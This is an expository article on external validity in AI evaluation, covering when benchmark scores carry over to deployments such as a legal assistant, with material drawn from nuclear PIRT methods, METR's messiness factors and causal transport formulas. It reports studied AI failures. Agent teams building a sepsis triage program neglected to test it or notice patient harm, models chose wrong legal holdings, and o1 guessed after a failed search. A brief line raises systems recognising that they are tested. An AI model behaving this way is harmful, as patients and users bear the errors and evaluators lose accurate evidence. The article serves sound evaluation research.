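# How Evaluators Identify Relevant Differences Between Test and Deployment Conditions

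## What makes a difference between a test and its deployment relevant

Developers and outside evaluators test AI systems before other people come to rely on them. The most common test is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the system's outputs. The resulting numerical score describes how the system did on those tasks, but a law firm, a hospital or a regulator usually wants to know how it will do in real work, on cases that nobody has scored yet. The score is evidence about that work only to the extent that the differences between the two situations don't affect the outcome.

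A test and its deployment always differ in more ways than anyone could list, including the users, the wording of their requests, the date, the software around the model and the city where the server is located. Most of these differences don't matter, but some can make a good system perform badly. Evaluators have time to investigate only a handful, so they need a basis for choosing which ones.

Social scientists call this problem external validity, the degree to which a finding holds for people, settings, systems or times other than those in the study. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, credit Donald Campbell with separating it in 1957 from internal validity, which concerns whether a study reached the right conclusion about its own subjects. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023) gives the example of a drug that lowers blood pressure in patients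 in Germany but may not do so in Mexico, where diet and working conditions differ. Findley and his co-authors also distinguish between generalising a finding from a sample to the population it came from and applying it to a different population. They consider the second harder, and AI deployment mostly involves the second, since the benchmark's questions did not come from the law firm's files.

Researchers mention external validity more often than they examine it. Findley and colleagues coded more than 1,000 articles from twelve social science journals and found that roughly 65% mentioned it, but very few had a dedicated discussion. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, examined a related question, whether benchmarks measure what they claim to measure. About half of the articles discussed this, and nearly all had at least one weakness. According to *Why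 External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation*, new methods often disappoint even on datasets that closely resemble those in their own papers.

### The legal assistant, field by field

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, illustrates the problem with an invented but ordinary case. A developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for a language model. Each test question came with a fixed set of legal materials, and a scorer compared the model's answer with a reference answer. An employment-law group in Ontario is now considering a product that contains the model. A lawyer types in a research request, the application searches the firm's licensed legal database and drafts a one-page memo, and a lawyer reviews the memo line by line before it leaves the firm. The firm would allow only requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable or what period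 of notice is reasonable.

Reynolds describes a test or deployment setting with five fields. The object is the thing under evaluation. The population is the rule for deciding which cases count. It has to be a rule because a list gives no way to tell whether a new case belongs. The conditions are the circumstances of operation, the outcome is what the evaluator records, and the period covers the span of time and the version of the system. For the test setting, the fields describe the evaluation as it ran, and for the deployment setting, they describe the use someone has in mind.

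| Field | Test setting | Deployment setting |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One named build of the language model | The model with its database index, search settings, prompts, drafting template, citation checker and lawyer's review |
| Population | Unseen questions written to set templates, each with its source text | Research requests from the firm's log, on two questions of Ontario employment law |
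| Conditions | Fixed prompt, decoding settings, tool access and scorer | The firm's database and its written review instructions |
| Outcome | Whether an answer is correct | Whether a substantive defect remains in the final memo |
| Period | The date of the evaluation | The next six months |

The developer's report that the model does well on legal tasks and the firm's report that it performs legal tasks can both be true, even though every field in the table has changed. The phrase "legal tasks" doesn't specify which cases count, so it gives an evaluator nothing to compare. It also hides specific kinds of error. For example, a memo can be defective because the search missed the controlling case, but a model that receives its source text with the question can't make that mistake.

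The label is no more precise in published research. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) surveyed the empirical studies of legal AI and found that they measured different things: hallucinations (invented or false statements) in general-purpose models, errors in commercial research tools, law professors' preferences between AI answers and colleagues' answers, and the checking of citations. Conditions can also differ within one task. According to *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), whether an authority supports a proposition depends on jurisdiction, date, forum, procedural posture and the status of the source. Any of these can differ between test and use even when the label is the same.

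*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a case in which an exam result was a poor guide to daily work. A public defenders' office, encouraged partly by the news that GPT-4 had passed the bar exam, had experienced lawyers put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a tool that answers from documents its user supplies. Although the tool had relevant briefs to work from, 66% of its outputs had problems, including wrong citations and a failure to handle legal nuance. The comparison is not clean, because a different system had passed the exam, but the office did reason from an exam to daily work, as buyers do.

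Filling in five fields shows an evaluator where the settings differ, but not which differences matter, and each field can be split into any number of smaller ones. Findley and colleagues use a similar scheme for social science, with units, treatments, outcomes, settings and time. They add a sixth dimension, mechanisms, which are the processes by which a cause produces its effect. This addition matters because nobody can infer a mechanism from a description of the two settings.

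### Relevant to which claim?

Findley and colleagues describe validity as a property of a study's inferences, not of its design. Asking whether a benchmark is externally valid therefore only makes sense relative to a target claim, the specific statement about deployment that a test result is supposed to support. "Legal capability transfers to practice" is too vague to be a target claim. Reynolds would replace it with a statement that observations could contradict, such as that fewer than 3% of final memos on eligible termination-clause requests will contain a substantive defect.

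A relevant difference, then, is one between test and deployment that could make the target claim false or leave it unsupported. The legal assistant must search a database, whereas the model in the test was given the texts it needed. This difference is highly relevant to the claim about final memos. It is irrelevant to the more modest claim that the same model will answer further questions from the same templates about as well as it answered the first batch, because answering those questions involves no search. The settings and the test result are the same in both cases, so the relevance of the difference depends on the claim.

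Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, make the same kind of argument about real benchmarks. Experts have already tidied the questions in legal benchmarks by putting the facts in a sensible order, removing irrelevant ones and making the procedural position clear. Lou and Shin accept that a benchmark score may be a reasonable proxy for how well a model will help lawyers, who do this tidying themselves. But the tidying becomes a serious gap between test and deployment if the claim is that the model will widen access to justice for people without a lawyer. Court officials report that such litigants often leave out material facts or bury them in a long narrative, and about three quarters of civil cases in American state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer. Lou and Shin's case rests on this argument rather than on their small experiment with typing errors and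 padding, which used 100 questions and three older models.

The second half of the definition, "or leave it unsupported", covers differences that may turn out to be harmless. Suppose the firm's database supplier rebuilds its index in month four. The assistant may work just as well afterwards, but nobody has observed it with the new index, so a claim about all six months is unsupported for the last two or three.

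If "could affect the outcome" is read too loosely, every difference is relevant, even the city where the server is located. A difference should therefore count as relevant only if there is some reason to think it might affect the outcome. Everyone has such a reason when the index is new, but no one has one when only the server's city has changed. Judgements of relevance thus depend on background knowledge from the start, and people with different knowledge will make them differently.

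Reynolds concedes that tying relevance to claims lets an evaluator rescue a failing claim by narrowing it until it passes, and that each narrowing makes some awkward difference irrelevant by definition. Writing the claim down before the results come in limits this but does not prevent it, so one still has to ask whether the claim that passes is useful to the firm.

Evaluators who build explicit arguments for safety use the word "defeater" for a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from one to the other. The difference between supplied and searched texts becomes a defeater when someone writes it down as an objection, such as "The search may miss the controlling case." Some defeaters have nothing to do with deployment. If the scorer marked wrong answers as right, the result is wrong even for the test itself.

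### Why the scores cannot do the choosing

It would be convenient if the test data themselves revealed which differences matter. They cannot, for a reason that the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave in the 1950s with an example about emeralds. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a gemmologist has examined many emeralds before some time *t*, and all were green. Goodman then defines a new word:

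*x* is grue if *x* is examined before *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue.

Every emerald in the gemmologist's notebook is both green and grue, so the notebook supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are green, the first one examined after *t* will be green, whereas if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. We can define any number of words like "grue", each leading to its own prediction.

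Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is illegitimate because its definition mentions a time. He defined a partner word, "bleen", with the colours swapped. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would need to mention a time to define "green" (grue if examined before *t*, otherwise bleen), so neither vocabulary has the better claim on logical grounds.

Now put a test set in place of the notebook. Say the model answers 450 of 500 supplied-text legal questions correctly. Following Reynolds, at least three descriptions of what it can do fit the result:

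- It reasons well about law.
- It answers legal questions well when somebody hands it the right text.
- It recognises patterns in questions from familiar sources.

All three descriptions predict the same results on the 500 scored items, but they differ on what a lawyer in Ontario can expect when she types in a request. On the first, she can expect a sound memo. On the second, she can expect one only if the search finds the right cases, and on the third, only if her request happens to resemble the familiar questions. Another 5,000 questions from the same templates would give a more precise estimate of the success rate but would not rule out any of the three descriptions. This is in one respect worse than the emerald case, because nobody seriously believes that emeralds are grue, whereas sensible people hold each of these three views about language models.

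Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, state a closely related point in terms of probability. Let *o* stand for everything the evaluator can record and *z* for something hidden, such as the kind of ability behind the answers. Let *p(o)* be the distribution of the records, and let *q(z | o)* be a proposed account of how the hidden thing relates to them. The account implies a joint distribution *p(o) q(z | o)*. Add this up over all values of *z*, and since the probabilities in *q* sum to one, the result is

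Σ<sub>z</sub> *p(o) q(z | o)* = *p(o)*,

whichever account one started with. Perfect knowledge of the records thus leaves the choice of account open, unless the evaluator brings in a further assumption or a different kind of observation. More data of the same kind will not help.

The grue problem also arises in real benchmarks. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) examines CaseHOLD, a set of excerpts from American court opinions. Each excerpt cites an earlier case, and the model must choose from five options the holding, which is what the court took the earlier case to have decided. The right holding is always listed, so a model that scores well could be finding the right holding or just picking the listed one that fits best. To tell these apart, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 items and added the option "none of these" to every item.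 Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Perplexity's pplx-decider had scored almost the same on the original items, at 88.2% and 88.1%. When the right holding was missing, Gemini picked a wrong one in 37.8% of items and pplx-decider in 56.5%. The models tested were small and cheap, and the text-generating ones ran at low reasoning settings, so these rates shouldn't be assumed to hold for the strongest systems, but equal scores could hide a similar difference between those systems too.

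A second case concerns the period field. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models Chinese civil disputes from around the time the country's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. Which law governs a dispute generally depends on when the events happened, not on when the court decides. All nine models scored above 70% where the new law governed and below 25% where the old law did. The models were familiar with the old statutes, since they were right 88% to 100% of the time when shown a provision and asked which version it came from. An evaluator who tested only recent disputes could not have told from the scores whether a model was applying the governing law or just the newest law. Models newer than these, which date from early 2026, may do better, but an Ontario firm with a dispute over an old contract would have good reason to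 check.

In both studies, the researchers first suspected a particular difference and then built cases that exposed it. They thought of the missing holding and the old dispute because they knew how legal work is done, not because of anything in the earlier scores.

Goodman's own solution was to prefer words with a better record in past predictions. People have made many predictions with "green" and hardly any with "grue", so he called "green" better entrenched. This rule works well for emeralds but may mislead evaluators of AI. "Legal reasoning" is entrenched through generations of exams taken by humans, and whether that record extends to language models is in dispute. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which connects Goodman's puzzle to machine learning, gives a reason for caution by noting that image classifiers and similar networks can rely on features of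 their inputs that humans find incomprehensible. Reynolds does not treat entrenchment as sufficient and asks only that evaluators state the rule by which they extend a result.

### Six places to look

If the scores cannot determine which differences are relevant, evaluators need another basis for choosing them. Reynolds writes of the list of plausible defeaters that "observations never determine that list by themselves". There are six main views about what that basis should be.

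- People who know the work, such as employment lawyers, should name the differences, because they understand how the outcome comes about.
- Evaluators should draw a causal model of the outcome and mark the places where its mechanisms may differ between the two settings.
- Records of past failures should guide the search, since a difference that has broken one system may break the next.
- Users, operators and the people whom the system affects should be asked, because they meet conditions that developers never see.
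- Evaluators should set out the argument for the claim and then try, deliberately, to find reasons to doubt each part of it.
- Evaluators should spend less effort on lists and draw cases directly from the deployment setting.

These views are partly compatible, and a careful evaluator might use several. They disagree on four questions. What happens to each method when the system can recognise that it is being tested? Which differences should evaluators investigate first, and who decides? Can anyone know that a list of differences is complete? Do structured audits, in which reviewers record answers to a fixed set of questions, find the differences that matter?

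## Finding differences from knowledge of the domain

An employment lawyer knows that the answer to a question about a termination clause can depend on another part of the contract. If someone showed her the Ontario firm's legal assistant, she might well ask what happens when a colleague pastes in only the clause.

An established field has a lot of knowledge that test scores can't supply. Much of it is about mechanisms, so it gives evaluators reason to ignore some differences, such as the city a server is in, and to worry about others, such as a change in the database index. It also covers failures that have never happened. For example, an engineer who understands boiling can name the conditions that would overheat a reactor's fuel without having seen a meltdown.

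### The ranking table of nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers can't break the main coolant pipe of a working reactor to see what happens, so they simulate the accident with computer programs, called codes, and check the codes against experiments in test rigs. A rig is usually smaller than the reactor and differs from it in many other ways. To decide which physical processes deserve attention, engineers draw up a Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table, or PIRT. Hanson, Wilson and colleagues developed one for the L-Reactor at the Savannah River Site, which made nuclear materials rather than electricity, in *Development of a PIRT (Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table)*.

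They began by specifying a scenario in which a pipe in one of the six coolant loops breaks clean through and one of the emergency cooling system's injection points also fails. They split the accident into two phases because different processes dominate each. In roughly the first two seconds, the flow of water past the fuel drops and may become unstable. After that, the outcome depends mostly on the emergency cooling water.

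Next they chose the quantity of interest, the measure of whether the reactor is still safe. They considered four for the first phase. The least restrictive was whether the fuel keeps a shape that water can still cool, but they doubted that anyone would have enough experimental data to evaluate it. They settled on the onset of significant voids (pockets of steam in the coolant), which was possibly stricter than necessary, but the data existed or soon would. Each phenomenon is ranked by its influence on this quantity, so a different quantity would have produced a different table.

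Three panels then ranked the phenomena separately. One had members from universities, national laboratories and industry, another consisted of safety analysts in Idaho, and the third came from Savannah River itself. Each panel divided the reactor into components and ranked them, then listed and ranked every plausible phenomenon in each component. A standard procedure for combining judgements merged the two sets of ranks into a single scale from 1 to 9.

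The panels' disagreements were informative. Two panels ranked flashing, the sudden boiling of water when its pressure falls, at 8 and 9. The Savannah River panel ranked it at 3 because its members thought it unlikely so early in the accident, but they agreed to a high rank pending confirmation. The Idaho panel ranked the distribution of pressure in the water chamber above the fuel at 9, while the others ranked it at 5 and 6. The Idaho members realised that trouble with a computer code on another task had influenced them, and they lowered their rank. When the panels could not settle a dispute, the phenomenon stayed on the list at the highest rank any panel had given it. In the end, about 27% of the plausible phenomena ranked 5 or above, and Hanson and colleagues called these dominant.

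This table ranked phenomena only by importance. In the version of the process that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now uses, described in its *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process*, experts also rank each phenomenon by how much is known about it. An important phenomenon needs an accurate model, but if the experts rank it as poorly understood, it needs an experiment first.

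Engineers compare the rig with the reactor only after that. A rig that resembles a reactor in every respect is difficult if not impossible to build, according to the NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), the guidance for staff who review such codes. Engineers therefore work out the ratios that govern each important phenomenon, such as the ratio of a fluid's inertia to its viscosity, and try to match them. Where a mismatch remains, they have to estimate its effect on the result. They may also run experiments at several scales, an approach covered in the *State of the art report on scaling in system thermal hydraulics*.

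The NRC guidance also warns about errors that cancel out. In one case, a code predicted the peak temperature of the fuel's metal casing well, even though it got the amount of steam in the core wrong. Reviewers must therefore compare the code with every important measurement, not just the final one. Similarly, in a trial at the law firm, the finished memos might all be sound even though the search missed cases, because the reviewing lawyers happened to know those cases already.

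### A ranking table for the legal assistant

The method doesn't depend on physics, so the firm could copy it. The scenario is a request about a termination clause, and the quantity of interest is the share of final memos with a substantive defect. The ranks below are invented, but an employment lawyer and an engineer could produce similar ones in an afternoon.

| Phenomenon | Importance | How well understood | In the benchmark? |
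|---|---|---|---|
| The model draws the wrong conclusion from the right text | High | Well | Yes |
| The search misses the controlling case | High | Partly | No |
| The answer depends on a contract term that the request leaves out | High | Poorly | No |
| The reviewing lawyer overlooks a defect | High | Poorly | No |
| The request contains typing errors | Low | Partly | No |

The benchmark gives the firm information about the first row, typing errors. These are a real difference between test and deployment, but the lawyer ranks them low, so the firm should spend its effort on the other three rows. It can test the search separately, using requests whose controlling cases a lawyer already knows, and then run the whole product to see how the parts interact. The NRC requires both kinds of test for reactor codes.

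Official guidance for AI already gives domain experts a role, but mostly late in the evaluation. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI), recommends them particularly for labelling data, grading outputs and validating results. It also lists production conditions for evaluators to reproduce, including the tools, the filters, the memory of earlier sessions and how users access the system. The list is sensible but general, and the Singapore AISI considers rigorous sector-specific benchmarks an open challenge. With a ranking table, evaluators would consult the same experts before writing any test cases.

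### Medical models and automated cars

Engineers who build computer models of medical devices make a comparison much like the one between rig and reactor. Under V&V 40, a standard published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in 2018, they first state the model's context of use, meaning its specific role in a decision about the device. They then assess applicability, which is how relevant the validation evidence is to that context. Suppose a model predicts the strain on a stent inside a patient's artery, but engineers have checked it only against stents in a straight plastic tube. Someone who knows arteries will point out that real ones curve and can contain deposits. The engineers must then explain why the evidence still applies or collect more.

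Developers of automated cars write down in advance the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which they intend the system to work, including geography, weather, roads and traffic. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, treat the ODD as part of the safety claim, so anyone who extends the claim to other conditions needs additional evidence. They discuss a study of 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. Counting miles accounts for the fact that a larger fleet has more chances to crash, but the comparison with human drivers still depends on whether the humans drove on similar roads in similar conditions.

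An ODD deals with many differences by exclusion. If snow is outside the domain, nobody has to show that the car drives well in snow, though somebody should show that it won't set off in a blizzard. The firm's rule that the assistant may handle only two kinds of request works the same way. However, an ODD doesn't rank the conditions inside the domain. Rain and darkness may both be permitted, and evaluators need separate knowledge of cameras and road markings to suspect that the two together are worse than either alone.

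### Sixteen ways for a task to be messy

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried something similar for AI agents that write software. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured how long a task could be, in human working time, before a model's chance of completing it fell to 50%. On their tasks, this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They then asked whether the result would hold for real work, which tends to be less tidy than benchmark tasks.

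To find out, they listed 16 "messiness" factors. Each factor had to represent a way that real tasks might be systematically harder than the test tasks, and it had to be relevant to the performance of AI agents. Examples include a changing environment, a resource that runs out, mistakes that can't be undone and scoring that isn't fully automatic. Two contractors and a researcher marked each factor as present or absent in the longer tasks, and each task's messiness score was the number of factors present.

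The test tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Evaluators can therefore see, before looking at any model's results, that the test tasks are less messy than some of the work people care about.

Success on messier tasks was also lower than their length alone would predict. Each additional messiness factor lowered it by "roughly 8.1%", which could mean percentage points or a share of the predicted success. The plot shows observed minus predicted success, which implies percentage points, but elsewhere in the paper Kwa and colleagues divide that difference by the predicted success. If the predicted success is 50%, one extra factor lowers it to about 42% on the first reading and 46% on the second. The first reading fits the plotted data better.

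Neither version should be extrapolated far beyond the tasks in the study. At 8.1 points per factor, the success rate on a task with 12 factors would be about 71 points lower than on a task with the average 3.2. The best model in the study, OpenAI's o3, completed only 65% of the tasks in the main set, so the straight line would soon predict a success rate below zero. Kwa and colleagues also warn that they chose factors they expected models of the time to struggle with. This probably exaggerates the effect, and they expect the adjustment to work less well for models released much later, including today's.

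On tasks that take a person less than an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the less messy half. Messiness was relevant to a claim about how often an agent will succeed but, in these data, not to a claim about how fast agents are improving. The trend could still be slower on much messier work, because no task in the messier half scored above 8 for messiness.

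Two smaller experiments in the same paper show how expert judgement can go wrong. In one, the researchers modified a task that involved finding a fact in a set of files. They gave the files and folders meaningless names and made the question less specific about where to look. The changes made the task slower for people, who needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but raised the success rate of OpenAI's o1 from 34% to 50%. The original question had mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly those words, found nothing because the file used "ARA report", and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely.

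In the other experiment, three models worked on real issues from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. One job took a maintainer less than five minutes and mainly involved adding comments to ten files, yet no model completed it in 30 attempts. Familiarity with the codebase seems to have mattered a great deal here, but it isn't one of the 16 factors, although Kwa and colleagues discuss it elsewhere.

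### Borrowing a theory from another field

Kwa and colleagues noted that none of their tasks involved other autonomous agents, and they suspected that coordination would make tasks harder. Once evaluators know of a difference like this, they can decide what to look for by borrowing a theory from a field that has studied a similar situation. For example, social psychologists have long studied diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else.

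*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to the difference between single agents and teams of agents. Developers mostly test a model's safety by examining one agent at a time, but companies increasingly deploy agents in teams. Shen, Zhu and colleagues had already found a gap between the two across 12 tasks, in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026). Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents and teams directly, using five Claude models from Anthropic and running each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times.

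In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals on the data provided, so each one showed how the agents had traded safety against cost. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a project manager divided it among eight coders who couldn't message one another. In a second task, a news recommender, avoiding misinformation conflicted with getting more views.

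| Model | Sepsis: team's shortfall | Recommender: team's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 15 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 14 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 17 points |
| Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |

The shortfall is how far the team's average safety score fell below the single agent's. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest shortfall on one task and the smallest on the other, so neither its single-agent score nor its result on one team task would have predicted its result on the other.

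To see whether diffusion of responsibility explained the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues had a Claude model read the transcripts of each run and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Across all five models on the sepsis task, single agents scored 0.241 higher than teams on a scale from 0 to 1. Once a regression held the three behaviours constant, the difference fell to 0.039, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

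On the recommender task, the same calculation gave only 16%, and the effect was not statistically significant. Teams there noticed harm in only about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. Even the 84% is not a causal share, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed who tested and who fixed.

Changing the team provides better evidence. If responsibility is the problem, making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program should help. Doing this alone raised the team's score by 26 points on the sepsis task, but by less than 2 on the recommender. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain on the sepsis task to 32 points. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help.

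In this case, Shen and colleagues measured the gap before the theory was used to explain it, and Srinivasan and colleagues cite the success of the safety lead as their reason for suspecting diffusion of responsibility. The theory narrowed the question from whether there is one agent or nine to whether anyone owns the result. An evaluator can check this in a new team before the team does any harm, but has to measure how much it matters for each task.

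### When the field has no theory yet

An obvious objection is that this approach works badly for language models, even if it works well for reactors. Reactor engineers can rank phenomena because physicists worked out the behaviour of fluids and heat long ago. Nobody has comparable equations for what a model will do when a file has an odd name, and the o1 result suggests that intuitions from human work can be wrong. On this view, a panel of experts on a new technology would mostly be ranking its own guesses.

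Nuclear engineers use the method on designs that nobody has built. *Next Generation Nuclear Plant Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs) Volume 1*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, covers a gas-cooled reactor that was still at the conceptual stage. The NRC held another exercise in April 2019 on fuel rods with a new chromium coating, had the report by June, and says the exercise played a major part in its interim guidance. This is possible because experts also rank how well each phenomenon is understood, so they can mark one as important and poorly understood without claiming to know how it will turn out.

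This reply is only partly convincing. A new reactor still follows known physics, so the experts on those panels knew far more about their subject than anyone knows about the inside of a language model. The reply works better for the parts of a deployment that aren't new. Employment law, hospital triage and team management all existed before the systems now being used in them. A lawyer who knows nothing about neural networks can name the ways a request may be incomplete, but she can't reliably predict how the model will respond to them.

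The NRC tells its reviewers that the early stages of such rankings can be subjective and rely heavily on expert opinion, so experts should revise them using experiments and analysis. The first ranking deserves less trust for AI than for a reactor, but it is also much easier to test. METR needed only about a hundred runs to learn that scrambled file names did not hurt o1's performance, while reactor engineers may have to build a new test rig to check one row of their table. A causal graph also shows how the phenomena affect one another, which a ranking leaves out.

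## Finding differences from causal models

The ranking table for the legal assistant lists a missed case and an overlooked defect in separate rows, but in practice they are connected. A reviewing lawyer who checks every citation will find any that the model invented, but she may not notice a case that the search never returned. A causal model represents such connections by setting out the steps that lead to an outcome. Evaluators who use one hold that a difference between test and deployment matters only if it changes at least one of those steps, so a rebuilt database index may matter but the server's city does not.

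### Five principles of generalisation

Scientists almost never draw formal random samples when they generalise a causal finding, according to Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experiments and Generalized Causal Inference*. They rely on five principles instead:

- **Surface similarity.** They check whether the study resembles the target in obvious ways. The benchmark and the law firm both involve legal questions.
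- **Ruling out irrelevancies.** They identify features that do not change the result, such as the font of a request.
- **Making discriminations.** They identify features that limit the result, such as the jurisdiction.
- **Interpolation and extrapolation.** They estimate results between the values tested and, with much more difficulty, beyond them. A tool that handles contracts of 5 and 50 pages can probably handle 20 pages, but 500 is less certain.
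- **Causal explanation.** They develop and test theories of how the effect comes about.

Causal explanation supports the other methods because it gives a reason for calling one feature irrelevant and another limiting. Shadish and his co-authors discuss an experiment in which nurses at a Montreal hospital gave patients awaiting surgery a tour of the building and basic facts about their operation. Suppose the facts helped patients recover and the tour did not. Another hospital could then drop the tour, but not the facts, and still expect the benefit. Someone who judged only by surface similarity would consider the two omissions equally serious.

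### Selection diagrams

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim (2014) formalized this idea in *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*. They complain that writers on external validity mostly list threats, or ways a result might fail to carry over, and seldom state the conditions under which it would. They say researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because citing a threat looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. Such lists are still popular. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts Shadish, Cook and Campbell's framework to trials of AI tools, includes one, though it also recommends that each study state the users, tasks and AI system its findings cover.

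Pearl and Bareinboim start with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A function, *v = f(pa, u)*, represents the mechanism that sets each variable's value. Here *pa* stands for the variables with arrows into *v*, and *u* for influences that the diagram leaves out. For each variable, the analyst asks whether the function or the distribution of outside influences might differ between the two settings. If either might, she adds a selection mark, a small square with an arrow into that variable. The diagram with these marks is called a selection diagram.

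Leaving out a selection mark also commits the analyst to a definite claim that the mechanism behind that variable is the same in both settings. The omission may be an oversight, but someone else can still dispute the claim. When a phenomenon is missing from a ranking table, by contrast, readers can't tell whether the experts thought it trivial or never thought of it.

Suppose the Ontario firm has tried out its legal assistant thoroughly, and a second firm wants to adopt the same product. An analyst might fill in the marks like this:

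| Step | Mark? | Reason | What the second firm should measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of request | Yes | Its lawyers leave out contract terms more often | How often each type occurs in its own log |
| Search | No | Same database, index and settings | Nothing |
| Draft | No | Same model, prompts and template | Nothing |
| Review | Yes | Junior lawyers do the reviewing | How many known defects its reviewers catch |

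The second firm can count request types without running the assistant, and it can test its reviewers on the first firm's old drafts. If the two missing marks are justified, it doesn't have to repeat the work on searching and drafting.

For larger diagrams, Pearl and Bareinboim give rules for working out, before anyone collects data, whether the available information can determine the answer and which measurements are needed. In one of their examples, two of the variables don't need to be measured. The rules also let an analyst ignore a mark that points only at the treatment. If the firms differ only in how readily lawyers choose to use the assistant, an experiment that assigned it at random needs no adjustment for that difference. An analyst who marks every variable assumes that the settings may share no mechanism, so nothing carries over from the first to the second.

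### The transport formula

The simplest case is one in which the settings differ only in their mix of cases. Suppose a hospital tests a system that extracts drug doses from patient records. The system gets the dose right on 90% of typed records and 60% of handwritten ones. In the test, 80% of the records are typed, so the overall success rate is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%.

At a second hospital, only 30% of the records are typed. If the two success rates stay the same, the system should achieve

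0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%.

The second hospital can make this prediction without running the system, because all it needs is a count of its records. This is an instance of what Pearl and Bareinboim call a transport formula:

*P\*(y | do(x))* = Σ<sub>z</sub> *P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)*.

Here *x* is the use of the system, *y* is a correct dose and *z* is the record's format. The asterisk marks probabilities in deployment. The expression *do(x)* means that someone puts the system to use, which is different from observing the places that happened to adopt it. The formula takes the success rate for each format from the test and the share of each format from deployment.

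The calculation is valid provided that the selection marks carry no further information about the outcome once we know the format and someone has set *x* by intervention. In the example, this holds if the only mark points at the format. The condition or the calculation can fail in several ways.

The success rates themselves may change. If doctors at the second hospital have worse handwriting and the system reads only 40% of it correctly, the overall success rate is 55%. The diagram would then need a mark on the outcome, and reweighting the original 60% cannot correct the prediction.

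Format may also be only a proxy for the actual cause of failure. Suppose every handwritten record in the test was old, and the system failed on old records because they used obsolete abbreviations, not because they were handwritten. If the second hospital's records are all recent, the true success rate is 90%, but the formula still gives 69% because 70% of the records are handwritten. Pearl and Bareinboim make this point with a trial in Los Angeles whose results vary with language skill, which is only a proxy for age. They show that the same data can fit one diagram in which reweighting is correct and another in which it introduces an error. The hospital would have to test some recent handwritten records to find out which diagram is right.

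The system may also change the mix of typed and handwritten records. Staff may learn that it does worse on handwritten records and start typing. If 80% of the records end up typed, success rises to 84%, and an evaluator who used the mix from before the system arrived would underestimate it. When *x* affects *z*, the weights have to be *P\*(z | do(x))*, the shares of each format with the system in use. An evaluator could estimate these shares from wards that already use the system, as long as no other difference between the wards affects the format.

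Finally, the test must include every kind of case for which the formula needs a success rate, a requirement statisticians call positivity. If the second hospital also stores transcripts of dictation, the test provides no success rate for them. *Transporting the effect of the ASSIST school‐based smoking prevention intervention*, which applied a trial's results to later surveys of young people in England, lists positivity among its assumptions.

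Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains why reweighting accounts for so few of the differences between populations. Two populations can differ in how common a factor is, how strongly it acts, or whether it acts through the same causal pathway. Reweighting adjusts only for how common it is. In his example, extra lessons may help pupils in one place review their schoolwork but harm pupils in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs help. Knowing how many pupils in the second place take extra lessons would not show whether the lessons help or harm them.

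### Two matching studies, one wrong prediction

In the hospital example, the two settings differ in an obvious way. Reynolds describes a case in which two studies match in all five fields (object, population, conditions, outcome and period), yet combining them gives a wrong answer.

One study compares several legal drafting systems and finds that those with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts. A second study finds that reviewing lawyers catch 90% of draft defects. Both studies use the same systems, requests and definition of a defect, so it seems safe to multiply a system's rate of defective drafts by the 10% that reviewers miss.

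Let *B* be the benchmark score, *D* whether the draft is defective, and *Z* whether the final memo is. For a target population *T*, the probability of a defective memo at a given score is

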